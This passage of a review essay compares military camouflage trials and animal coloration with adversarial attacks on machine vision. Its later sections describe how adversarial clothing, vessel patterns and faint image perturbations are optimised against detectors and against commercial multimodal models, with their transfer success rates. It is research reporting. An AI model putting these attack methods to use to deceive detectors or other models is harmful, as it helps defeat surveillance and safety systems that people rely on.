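In the overall rankings of the 13 patterns, the UCP came ninth in the desert, eighth in the urban scenes and twelfth in woodland. MultiCam came sixth, fourth and sixth in the same settings. No other pattern beat MultiCam in all three.

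NSRDEC also compared each pattern with the 12 others in every scene, for 108 comparisons per pattern. The UCP was significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in 62. MultiCam was significantly better in 44 and significantly worse in 34, and the Syrian pattern was significantly better in 53 and significantly worse in 22.

MultiCam was versatile, but observers could find it from farther away than the best pattern for each setting. Based on the percentages in the table, the distance was about 1.1 times that of the best urban pattern, 1.3 times that of the best desert pattern and 2.8 times that of the best woodland pattern. NSRDEC concluded that two uniforms, one for woodland and one for desert and towns, would protect soldiers best in those places. It considered MultiCam a good option if the Army insisted on a single pattern, because a soldier in Afghanistan might cross mountains, irrigated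 land and a town on one mission.

In the test, MultiCam's average improvement over the three terrains was 23 per cent, the same as Desert Brush's and slightly below Desert MARPAT's 25 per cent. MultiCam leads only when woodland counts for more than a third of the total, so the test does not establish that it was the best compromise.

The experiment also did not show why MultiCam outperformed the UCP, because the two differ in colour, contrast and the shape of their markings. Lightness is the most likely explanation. The UCP combines pale grey, pale green and tan, while MultiCam blends darker greens and browns with small light and dark marks. In woodland, where MultiCam had its largest advantage, observers detected lighter patterns from further away. Soldiers surveyed after combat also disliked the UCP's colours but not its digital pattern. Lightness also mattered most in tests of artificial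 moths by Hughes, Briolat and colleagues.

The UCP ranked only ninth in the desert, where a pale pattern should have done well, so lightness does not explain all the results. The pattern's greyish tone may have been too far from the colour of sand and rock.

The test used only photographs of people standing still, upright and in the open, in late morning or around midday. The observers knew that every series contained exactly one person, so the test did not measure false alarms or the advantage a target gains from appearing rarely. It also used only nine scenes, and the rankings changed from scene to scene. For example, MultiCam ranked first in desert sage but seventh among desert rocks.

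### What remains visible at a distance

A person with normal sight can separate details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. That is 7 millimetres at a distance of 25 metres, 3 centimetres at 100 metres and 12 centimetres at 400 metres. Smaller markings blend into their average colour. If a jacket has equal-width stripes, too fine to see, that alternately reflect 5 per cent and 45 per cent of the light, it looks like plain cloth that reflects 25 per cent.

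A pattern with a single size of marking suits only some distances. Small marks blur into a plain surface when the observer is far away. Large patches stay visible from farther away, but up close they can look too smooth against leaves or gravel.

Multi-scale patterns, including digital ones such as MARPAT, combine the two by grouping small marks into larger light and dark areas. Up close, the marks resemble the texture of the ground, and from further away the larger areas still break up the body. The blocks need not be square, because an observer too far away to see the corners cannot tell a square from a blob. Small blocks help little if the larger areas they form have nearly the same lightness, because the whole pattern then fades to one tone. This may have been another weakness of the UCP.

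Some animals benefit when their colours blend at a distance. The bright yellow and blue-black colours of the poison frog *Dendrobates tinctorius* warn predators that it is toxic. In *Distance-dependent defensive coloration in the poison frog Dendrobates tinctorius, Dendrobatidae*, Barnett, Michalis and colleagues (2018) modelled predators' vision and asked people to find frogs on a screen at different resolutions. The frog was very easy to detect at close range, but from a distance its colours blended and camouflaged it. In a field experiment, survival depended on the background, as expected for camouflage and less so for a warning signal alone.

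From a distance, the orange and black stripes of the cinnabar moth caterpillar blend into a colour close to that of the background, according to *Distance-dependent aposematism and camouflage in the cinnabar moth caterpillar (Tyria jacobaeae, Erebidae)* (Barnett, Cuthill and Scott-Samuel, 2018). *Signal detectability and boldness are not the same* reports that well-defended sea slugs became much less detectable as viewing distance grew, while apparently undefended ones changed little. The species differed clearly in detectability at 2 to 10 centimetres but hardly at all at 30 centimetres.

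These animals can survive being obvious at close range because they are poisonous or taste bad. Soldiers usually can't take that risk, though being recognisable nearby can be useful. Cuthill, who took part in the frog study, pointed out in a University of Bristol press release that soldiers need their allies to recognise them as well as their enemies to miss them.

### Dark patches and digital patterns in an eye-tracking test

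*Efficiency Analysis of Disruptive Color in Military Camouflage Patterns* tested whether adding black patches to a military pattern makes it harder to find. The researchers placed transport vehicles on aerial photographs of woodland, grassland and desert. Each vehicle had a three-colour pattern of digital blocks or large patches, with or without the extra black. Thirty-two students had 50 seconds to find up to eight vehicles in each picture while a device tracked their eyes.

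In woodland, the black patches delayed discovery by 3.84 seconds on average and reduced the share of vehicles found by 15 per cent. In the desert, people found vehicles with the patches 3.39 seconds sooner. The patches made no clear difference on grassland, where people found nearly every vehicle anyway. The researchers' explanation is that black resembles the shadows between trees, while the desert pictures had few dark areas for it to match. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each terrain had only eight matched pairs of vehicles, but the opposite results in woodland and desert are consistent with earlier findings that disruptive markings fail when they have more contrast than the background.

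Digital blocks and large patches gave almost the same results. These results are weak evidence about digital camouflage up close, because the vehicles spanned only 20 arcminutes, about the same as a standing person 300 metres away, and observers could hardly tell the two patterns apart at that size. When the researchers enlarged the vehicles to as much as 50 arcminutes in woodland, all of them became easier to find, but the black patches tended to make more difference.

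### Machines as substitutes for human observers

Testing patterns on people is slow, so military researchers have looked for software that can predict what people will miss. In *Hiding in Plain Parameters*, Duijnhouwer (2026) writes that researchers usually choose between testing a few hand-picked patterns on people and using automated measures that may not reflect human perception.

One way to assess camouflage by machine is to build software that imitates the early stages of human vision. In *Camouflage Assessment*, Volonakis, Matthews and colleagues photographed a helmet with different covers in a wood and on a heath, 3.5 to 7.5 metres from the camera. Forty-two people saw pairs of scenes for a quarter of a second each and said which contained the helmet. The software analysed the same photographs with edge filters of several widths. The correlation between its results and people's was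 0.87 to 0.93, except for detection in colour on the heath, where it was 0.68.

There were only five covers in the wood and six on the heath, and one was the bright blue of United Nations peacekeepers. A single very easy target can produce a high correlation even if the software ranks the better patterns badly. People also tended to outperform the software on three of the military patterns.

An ordinary object detector can also track human performance, even though it was not designed to. In *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks*, Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet (2022) applied the detector YOLO to a camouflaged soldier moving through a rural scene and found that its scores agreed closely with people's assessments. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports that later work by Van der Burg's group found disagreements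 at close range.

According to Van der Burg's profile at SPIE, a society for optics research, the researchers also used YOLO's scores to evolve better colours for a soldier's clothing. The best colours for one spot differed from the best for a whole scene, as the theory of compromise predicts. The group then tested the machine-optimised results on human observers. However, the software could change only the colours, so it had little room to find a weakness peculiar to the network.

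### Patterns optimised to fool a network

Adversarial patterns give the optimisation more freedom. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, a 2020 study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues tried to make networks label frigates as civilian ships. The networks only had to classify the ships, not find them. The researchers marked an area on each photographed frigate, and a second network learned to fill it with a misleading pattern.

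The researchers first filled the area with a checkerboard and with pieces of cruise ships. Every classifier still classified the frigates as military with high confidence, so covering the area alone did not cause errors. A pattern designed to fool one small network did so in five of six test photographs. It also fooled a deeper network, trained on the same pictures, in one of the six, but it fooled none of the three networks trained on a broader collection of ships.

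The team also made a pattern against four networks at once, aiming to lower their confidence rather than fool any one of them completely. Each network labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian and at least one as military. The researchers did not test this pattern on a fifth network. The sample of six photographs is so small that a success rate of five in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent.

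Løkken and colleagues had earlier found that such patterns tolerated added noise better than a loss of contrast or resolution. Haze and distance cause both kinds of loss at sea. They did not test people, who might well recognise a painted frigate from its shape and guns.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, bases its patterns on the look of real camouflage. A Voronoi pattern starts with a set of coloured points. Every place on the cloth takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular patches like those of splinter camouflage. The optimisation can move the points but not change the colours, which come from fixed woodland, coastal, desert, urban and night palettes.

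The researchers compared each optimised pattern with random ones that had the same colours and number of points. When simulated people wore the random patterns, the detector YOLOv10 had an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70, depending on the palette. The optimised patterns lowered it to between 0.26 and 0.29. With colours and numbers matched, most of the difference must come from how the patches were arranged.

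A smaller patch pasted onto photographs had much less effect, lowering average precision from 0.45 to between 0.39 and 0.42. The clothing patterns also worked on new backgrounds and against other versions of YOLO. The average drop across these detectors was 0.37, and the smallest was 0.18.

In the researchers' tests, which were all digital, an optimised pattern repainted with another palette did no better than a random one. Lightening a single dark colour could raise the detector's average precision by about 0.17. A faded uniform could therefore lose part of its effect on a detector while still matching the ground fairly well for people. An army could not turn its woodland version into a desert version just by changing the dyes, as the Marines did with MARPAT, but would have to optimise the arrangement again for each palette.

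### Clothing that looks like camouflage

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026) describes a shirt and trousers covered in small tiles with camouflage-like shapes. The optimisation adjusts both the tiles and their arrangement across simulated changes in viewing direction, light and weather, as in expectation over transformation. In simulation, the clothing had an attack success rate of 97.5 per cent against the detector YOLOv5, compared with 12.8 per cent for random camouflage and 73.6 per cent for an earlier adversarial design that also resembled camouflage.

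The effect weakened with distance, while random camouflage became slightly more effective.

| Simulated distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79 points |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70 points |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 63 points |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 42 points |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 29 points |

At 9 metres, wearing any camouflage could account for more than half of the clothing's success rate. The loss of fine detail with distance probably explains much of the change. Viewing direction mattered less than distance. In simulation, the success rate stayed above 95 per cent at every horizontal angle tested and was 88.9 per cent from 30 degrees above.

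Wang and colleagues also had the clothing made and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. It evaded the detector more than 90 per cent of the time at most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. A person a few metres away in a corridor is obvious to anyone, whatever they are wearing, so this result does not show that ordinary camouflage works on people but fails on machines. At longer range in a natural scene, Van der Burg's group found that camouflage affected YOLO and people in similar ways.

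### One pattern for both observers

"Natural-looking" has two meanings in this research. It can mean that a pattern looks enough like normal clothing or camouflage that people do not find it suspicious, which is the goal of AdvTiles. It can also mean that the pattern matches the surroundings well enough that people do not notice the wearer, which is what military camouflage needs. A pattern can easily do one without the other. For example, a forest uniform worn in a desert looks like ordinary camouflage but is easy to see.

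Making an adversarial pattern look like camouflage may barely reduce its effectiveness against the detector. *AdvTiles* compares its camouflage-like tiles with older adversarial patterns that were repeated over the whole outfit and did not have to resemble camouflage. The three strongest of these had success rates of 94.6 to 97.2 per cent, no better than the tiles' 97.5 per cent. One of these patterns had a success rate of only 39.1 per cent before the researchers extended it over all the clothing, so coverage made far more difference than a conspicuous design.

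Matching a pattern to a particular scene seems to make it somewhat less effective against detectors. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) compared vehicle patterns optimised with and without a requirement to use the scene's colours. The patterns in scene colours scored better on two measures of similarity to the background, but were slightly less effective against the detector. Both measures are calculated from images and may not match what people notice.

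One pattern can plausibly work against both people and detectors because a distant person responds mainly to average colour, lightness and large patches, and many arrangements of small patches share these properties. The optimisation can choose among these arrangements for their effect on a detector while changing little that the person sees. The Voronoi results fit this account, because the random and optimised patterns used the same colours but differed greatly in their effect on YOLO. The researchers say that people cannot tell the two apart, but did not test this. Neither the Voronoi nor the AdvTiles study measured how well its patterns hide anyone from human observers.

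The two kinds of deception may also work at different distances. Matching the background helps most when the target is small in the view, whereas an adversarial pattern works only if the detector can resolve the arrangement of its patches. The longest distance in the AdvTiles simulation was 9 metres, and the shortest in the Army's test was 25 metres. A camera with a long lens could resolve the arrangement from much further away, so the number of pixels on the target matters more than the distance. With an ordinary lens, though, the pattern might fool a detector only at distances where a person would already have seen the wearer.

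## Patterns that work on different eyes and different models

The speckles on a plover's egg may have to hide it from both a gull and a fox, whose eyes differ. Similarly, an attacker who does not know the target model has to craft the adversarial input on a surrogate model. The input must then work on a target with different weights and often a different architecture.

### Colour channels and acuity

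A colour has to match its background for every type of colour receptor in the observer's eye, so each type adds a condition. Most mammals have two types, most people have three, and most birds have four. An animal that colours its fur with two pigments can adjust the amount of each. In principle, this lets it meet the two conditions for a deer's eye, but it would need luck to meet all four for a bird's.

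With several predators, the number of conditions a colour must meet depends on how much their receptors have in common. People with protanopia, a form of red-green colour blindness, lack one of the three usual receptor types but share the other two with everyone else. A colour that matches a leaf for ordinary human vision therefore also matches it for them, though many colours match only for them. A gull's receptors and a fox's respond to different ranges of wavelengths, so an egg that must be hidden from both could face as many as six conditions.

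Few animals need to match their background exactly. The bell-curve model of compromise camouflage included a width *w*, the amount of mismatch a predator overlooks. Suppose two equally common backgrounds differ by 3 units of lightness, and prey may meet a keen-eyed predator with a *w* of 1 or a dull-eyed one with a *w* of 2.

| Predator | Specialist's average survival | Halfway pattern's survival |
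|---|---|---|
| Keen-eyed | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Dull-eyed | 0.66 | 0.75 |

A compromise pattern can work against a predator with poor vision, but not against one with sharp vision. If each animal meets only one of the two predators, the compromise gives the higher average survival only when fewer than about a third of encounters are with the sharp-eyed one.

Lower acuity has much the same effect as greater distance. An eye with a tenth of a person's acuity sees about as much detail at 10 metres as the person sees at 100. Markings too fine for that eye to see can be tailored to a sharper-eyed predator without making the camouflage less effective against the weaker eye.

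### The best colours for two and three channels

In *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*, Fennell, Talas and colleagues (2019) measured how much a third colour channel helps a searcher. Ten people with normal colour vision looked for a plain sphere, partly hidden by the foreground, in photographs of an English wood and a Spanish desert, and pressed a key to show which side of the screen it was on. Software picked each sphere's colour at random from the 16.8 million that a screen can display. In half the sessions, it also converted the pictures to imitate protanopia, a form of colour blindness that leaves two colour channels.

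This gave 5,000 trials for each combination of place and type of vision, far too few to cover every colour. So the researchers trained 100 neural networks to predict response time from colour, averaged their predictions, and looked for the colours that were hardest and easiest to spot.

| Scene and vision | Hardest colours to find | Time for hardest | Time for easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, three channels | Dark green or khaki | 766 ms | 387 ms |
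| Forest, two channels | Dark olive | 952 ms | 458 ms |
| Desert, three channels | Light or dark beige | 595 ms | 374 ms |
| Desert, two channels | Light beige | 781 ms | 429 ms |

With two channels, people took 24 per cent longer to find the best-hidden colour in the forest and 31 per cent longer in the desert. Camouflage explains only part of this delay, since even the easiest colours took 15 to 18 per cent longer, perhaps because the participants, unlike people born with protanopia, had no experience of seeing this way. Four new volunteers later searched for colours that the networks had predicted would be easy, intermediate or hard to find, and their results agreed with the predictions.

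The colours that were hardest to find were similar for both kinds of vision, so khaki would be a sensible choice for hiding from both in the wood. A colour chosen only for two-channel viewers can be conspicuous to others. A tiger looks orange to us, but deer, its main prey, have two-channel vision and cannot reliably tell orange from green. Fennell and colleagues suggest that tigers have therefore been under little pressure to turn green, which would also need a pigment that mammals do not make. The experiment tested each kind of vision separately, so it does not show how much a compromise colour would reduce survival against a mixture of viewers.

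An extra colour channel can occasionally be a handicap. In 1992, Michael Morgan and colleagues reported that people with two-channel vision could detect objects in a geometric display that colour camouflage hid from people with three-channel vision. The random reds and greens distract only people who can tell them apart. In most of the research Fennell and colleagues review, three-channel vision still has the advantage overall, partly because shadows confuse it less easily.

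### People as substitutes for birds

Camouflage experiments have often used people in place of birds, although most birds have a fourth colour channel that extends into the ultraviolet. In 2016, Feng Xiao and Innes Cuthill compared the two by having wild birds and people search for the same targets on trees. The number of edges in the surrounding bark was the best predictor of detection for both. Differences in lightness between target and tree also mattered for people, whereas for birds the effect of the bark's complexity was large enough to hide any effect of colour match.

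In other experiments, common bark patterns and countershading fitted to the light also worked on both birds and people, but in the bark tests by Michalis's group, colour and texture combined differently for the two. Human searches therefore seem a reasonable guide to which kinds of camouflage work on birds, but a poorer guide to how the parts of a pattern combine or how many animals the pattern would save.

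### Why an attack on one model fools another

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial inputs transfer because networks learn the same fragile clues. They defined a feature as any function φ that takes an image and returns a score for each label. A feature is useful if it tends to give the correct label *y* a high score:

E[φ*ᵧ*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if the average stays above some positive level γ even after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

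E[min over δ of φ*ᵧ*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature helps a network classify images correctly, but an attacker can change it without anyone noticing. It might be a faint texture that distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Two networks trained on similar photographs would probably both learn the texture, so adding or erasing it would fool both.

Ilyas's group tested the idea with pictures that looked mislabelled. They altered each training picture until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those labels. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures.

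Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ten classes of small photographs. When the wrong labels were random, the new network recognised 62.0 per cent of ordinary test pictures, where guessing would have scored 10 per cent. When every wrong label was the next class on the list, the visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer, but the network still recognised 33.4 per cent.

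But some adversarial inputs seem to use no predictive features. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that an attacker can design an input to fool one network without changing the predictions of its retrained copies. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such inputs, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. They call these inputs adversarial bugs because each exploits a flaw in one particular set of weights.

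To find out how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, the researchers trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They measured how far the copies' average output moved when the adversarial input replaced the original, and divided this by the typical distance between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the change hardly affected the copies, while a score of 1 means it affected them as much as swapping one class for the other.

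The table shows the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, for a network trained normally and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions that still work when the weights shift slightly.

| Perturbation budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

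Most of the successful attacks with the smallest budget were close to bugs, but almost none of those with the largest budget were. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs, but the average change needed to alter predictive features stayed the same. The two weaknesses therefore seem to be separate, though Crawford and colleagues expect many inputs to exploit both to some degree. Printed patterns usually make far larger changes than 8/255, so they probably depend more on features than on bugs. The experiment did not test this, and its copies all had the same architecture.

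### Attacks built on several surrogates

An attacker who optimises against several surrogate models at once favours changes that work on all of them. The linear model of expectation over transformation applies here too, with gradients from different models in place of gradients from different views.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used this approach on commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Their attack makes a faint change to one photograph so that the model describes a different target photograph. They could not inspect the commercial models, so they worked with several public image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for a language model to use. The attack brings each encoder's representations of the whole picture and of small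 regions closer to those of the target photograph. It also averages over random changes in brightness, contrast and colour balance.

Tests in August 2026 used 1,000 pairs of photographs on each of five recent commercial models. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen picture at 0.5 or higher.

| Target model | New attack | Better of two earlier attacks |
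|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

The new attack succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on average. Under the same rule, the weakest method in a test on six older models succeeded only 0.1 per cent of the time, so the judge was not simply passing vague descriptions. All the pictures were digital, so the results do not show whether a printed version would work.

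Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also attacked three encoders together. They argue that the coarse part of a surrogate's gradient is common to many models, while the finest detail is mostly specific to that surrogate, so their method weakens the fine detail before each change to the picture. Across 15 models from seven companies, it generally did better than earlier attacks, with its largest gains on Anthropic's models.

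This resembles designing camouflage for a predator with poor acuity, where only the coarse pattern matters. The resemblance is limited because the method makes only the pixel changes coarser, while deliberately copying fine variation between regions in the encoders' internal description of the chosen photograph.

Using more surrogate models does not always help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose model-car tests came up earlier, optimised a vehicle texture against four detectors in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They report that an earlier multi-model method transferred less well than a single-model method when it was given a set of very different detectors. The detectors' gradients pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out. Sets of near-identical detectors added little beyond what one detector would have supplied.

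Liu and colleagues chose their four detectors by measuring the angles between the gradients of many candidates and picking those that had little in common. They then combined the gradients separately for each small area of the texture, because two detectors' gradients may differ on a car's door but be similar on its roof. In simulation, the resulting texture worked on more kinds of detector than textures built using only one.

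### Classifiers with hand-made features

If networks share weaknesses because they learn from similar data, a classifier that uses features chosen by an engineer might not share them. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* using histograms of oriented gradients, which divide a picture into cells and count how much of the edge in each cell runs in each direction. Four traditional classifiers and a small network had to recognise objects from these counts alone. The researchers made the adversarial inputs on VGG16, an ordinary network.

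At a budget of 4/255, the traditional classifiers lost between 16.6 and 59.1 per cent of their accuracy, depending on the classifier and the size of the cells and blocks. AlexNet, a standard neural network, lost 14.4 per cent. Networks and hand-made features both depend on edges, as the similarity of early filters suggests, so an attack on one could plausibly disturb the other.

The figures probably overstate the damage, because Hsain and colleagues tested the classifiers on altered versions of their training pictures. One classifier scored 74.3 per cent on the unaltered pictures but only 33.4 per cent in an earlier check on pictures it had not seen, so much of its accuracy came from memorising the training set. The most trustworthy result is for a linear classifier that scored about 42 per cent on both its training pictures and unseen ones. Its score fell to 27.4 per cent on the altered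 pictures, a loss of about a third. The experiment did not include random noise of the same size as a control, so any disturbance of the edges might have caused some of that loss.

Hsain and colleagues found that an attack that took one large step did more damage to the traditional classifiers than one that took many small steps, although the small steps fooled VGG16 more often. They present this as a reversal of what happens between networks, but Wang and colleagues found the same pattern between networks in their transfer benchmark. Inputs made on ResNet-50 in one step fooled VGG-16 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent for those made in many steps, even though the many-step inputs fooled ResNet-50 itself more often (99.6 against 49.2 per cent). Fitting an attack closely to the surrogate seems to reduce transfer somewhat, whatever the target. The single step may also disturb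 more of the picture, because it changes nearly every pixel by the full budget and the small steps may not.

### Robustly trained models

In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial inputs paired with their correct labels, which makes it harder to attack directly. Two studies seem to disagree about how attacks made on these robust models transfer.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained robust versions of 36 architectures. They made attacks on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a robust version of each. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

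| Attack made on | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks from robust models did more harm to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues think this is because robust models rely on an object's main parts, such as an ostrich's head, body and legs, while their ordinary models relied more on feather texture and background.

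Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, instead found that attacks transfer strongly mainly among robust models. In their main test, attacks made on one robust classifier fooled another only 1.4 to 13.6 per cent of the time, which they call strong relative to how hard the targets are to attack directly. A direct attack on the model with the 13.6 per cent rate succeeded only 42.0 per cent of the time, so the transferred attack was about a third as successful. In absolute terms, an attack made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 5.6 per cent of the time, about as often as attacks made on robust models fooled other robust models (5.8 per cent on average).

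The perturbation budget explains much of the difference. Awad and colleagues used 16/255, while Wang and Zheng's group used 4/255 for their main test. When Wang and Zheng's group also tried 16/255, attacks made on a robust model fooled four ordinary models an average of 78.5 per cent of the time. The same method applied to an ordinary model fooled three other ordinary models an average of 6.2 per cent of the time. Both studies therefore found that, at 16/255, robust models worked very well as surrogates for attacking ordinary ones.

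The two studies' robust models also differed in strength. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2/255. At 4/255, a direct attack cut their robust ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.6 to 13.2 per cent, a loss of more than three quarters. The robust ResNet-50 in the other study lost about a third of its accuracy under a similar attack. Strong transfer between robust models is less surprising when direct attacks also succeed easily.

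Wang and Zheng's group suspect that a large perturbation budget can damage a picture enough to confuse any model, even if the models share no particular weakness. Counting wrong answers doesn't show whether damage or a shared weakness caused them. Random changes of the same size would show how many errors come from damage alone, and a targeted attack would show whether different models make the same intended mistake.

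The 2026 study found a similar imbalance among purifiers, which clean a picture before it reaches a classifier. Attacks optimised through a strong purifier succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average across eight others and an undefended classifier. Those optimised through simple blurring succeeded 41 to 45 per cent of the time, and less than 20 per cent of the time against most of the stronger purifiers. The classifier behind the purifiers was always the same, so the attacks were not tested on a wholly unknown system. As with colour vision, a design that works on the more demanding observer often works on the less demanding one, but the reverse is less reliable. For protanopia this follows from the eye's receptors, whereas for purifiers it is only a tendency in the results.

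### Surviving changes and crossing models

Mathematically, surviving a change of view looks the same as fooling another model. If *t* dims a picture and *f* classifies it, the attacker faces the combined function *f*(*t*(*x*)), which is itself a classifier. Expectation over transformation on one surrogate therefore averages over a family of closely related models. It should help against an unfamiliar model to the extent that the transformations imitate the differences between that model and the surrogate.

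Several experiments have varied the transformations and measured how well attacks transfer between models. When Jia and colleagues stopped averaging over changes in brightness and colour, their attack's success rate on six older commercial models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points on one Gemini model to 31 on GPT-5.4. Both versions of the attack used the same 100 pairs of photographs. These pairs were easier than average, since the version with averaging succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time on the full 1,000.

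Mixing a little of another photograph into the picture gave 81.8 per cent in the same test, even though this imitates no viewing condition. The transformations may therefore help mainly by preventing the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, all 19 methods that transform the input transferred better on average than the basic attack they started from. Excluding the surrogate, the basic attack had an average success rate of 33.1 per cent, and the others ranged from 33.9 to 90.4, depending on the transformation. But averaging over small shifts in position raised success against a purifier from 13.3 to 32.3 per cent and lowered it against Swin, a transformer network, from 28.1 to 19.0.

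Crawford and colleagues varied whether adversarial inputs transferred between models and measured whether they survived changes to the image. They made one set in the ordinary way and designed another to leave retrained copies of the network unaffected. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the ordinary inputs kept the attacker's label 95.1 per cent of the time. The non-transferring inputs kept it 3.9 per cent of the time, and most returned to the correct label. Neither set had been optimised to survive these changes. But the network had been trained on the same kinds of change, so the gap may be smaller for changes that are new to it.

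These results support a strong link, but attacks on vehicle detectors show its limits. Liu and colleagues optimised textures against a single detector using realistic rendering, many viewing directions and distances, and four kinds of light. The textures worked well on that detector but poorly on very different ones such as ConvNeXt and RTMDet, so training on many views did not provide the transfer that training against other detectors would have.

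A small extension of the linear model can fit both findings. Suppose each gradient has three perpendicular parts: one shared by all models and views, one specific to the model, and one specific to that model in that view. For illustration only, let their squared lengths be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The table shows the gain from a step of length 1 along the average gradient.

| Gradients averaged | Gain on a surrogate in a new view | Gain on a new model |
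|---|---|---|
| One view of one model | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited views of one model | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| One view of each of four models | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited views of each of four models | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Averaging over views removes the part of the pattern specific to each view, which raises survival across views and transfer to other models by 29 per cent each. It does not remove the part specific to the surrogate model, so transfer soon reaches a limit. Adding surrogates raises that limit but weakens the attack on each of them. On this account, survival and transfer are separate properties with a common cause, and an experiment that improves one will often improve the other.

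A direct test would make printed patterns using few or many views and one or several surrogate models, then test every combination from new positions, both on detectors used to make the patterns and on detectors that weren't. Each experiment above covers only part of that design, and those with the clearest controls used digital images.

### Attacks that also sway people

If networks and people used the same features, attacks should transfer to people too. One way to check for common features is to see whether the two make mistakes on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of pictures by chance, so raw agreement can be misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

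κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agreed on 84 per cent of pictures, κ would be 0.5. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks of the time made very similar mistakes, but their agreement with people was little better than chance. This would help explain why attacks transfer between networks much more easily than from networks to people.

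Adversarial images made to fool networks also have some influence on people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made such images against a group of networks, to which they had added a stage that blurred the outer parts of each picture as the human retina does. They showed people each image for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations shifted people's choices towards the attacker's label. The same perturbations had less effect when turned upside down, so the shift did not come just from making the images harder to see.

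In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a picture, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the picture contained no cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. The effect was small, and a slight preference in a forced choice is very different from mistaking a vase for a cat. A faint change that reliably fools a network may therefore contain a little of what people see as cat-like, but far too little to hide an object from someone with unlimited time to look.

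## Observers that learn, move and add senses

Predators learn what hidden prey looks like, move to see it from another side, and poke at things to see what moves. Each method has a rough counterpart in the defence of machine-learning models. Researchers have tested learning more thoroughly than the other two.

### Learning to find a camouflaged target

In *Defeating Crypsis*, Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013) asked whether people learn to see through some kinds of camouflage faster than others. In four experiments, 420 people searched photographs of oak bark on a touchscreen for triangular grey "moths". Software made each moth's markings from the bark behind it, so no two were alike and people could learn only the features shared by moths of the same type. The dark patches stopped short of the outline on background-matching moths, while some reached it on disruptive moths. Both types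 came in low and high contrast.

The table compares high-contrast disruptive moths with low-contrast matching ones.

| What each person saw | People | Screens each | Difficulty | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type throughout | 180 | 20 | Harder to find | No clear difference |
| Four types at once | 40 | 20 | Harder to find | Faster |
| Five types in turn | 80 | 60 | Harder to find | No clear difference |
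| Two types in turn | 40 | 60 | Harder to find | Faster, but borderline (p = 0.052) |

The other 80 people searched for matching moths with and without a single white or green spot.

High-contrast disruptive moths were the hardest to find in every experiment that included them, but people clearly learned them faster in only one. In that experiment, people also learned high-contrast matching moths faster, and they learned low-contrast disruptive moths no faster than low-contrast matching ones. Troscianko and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to contrast rather than disruption. They suggest that low-contrast moths would become just as hard to find after enough encounters, but this extends the trend beyond the data, in which the disruptive moths were still harder to find after 20 screens.

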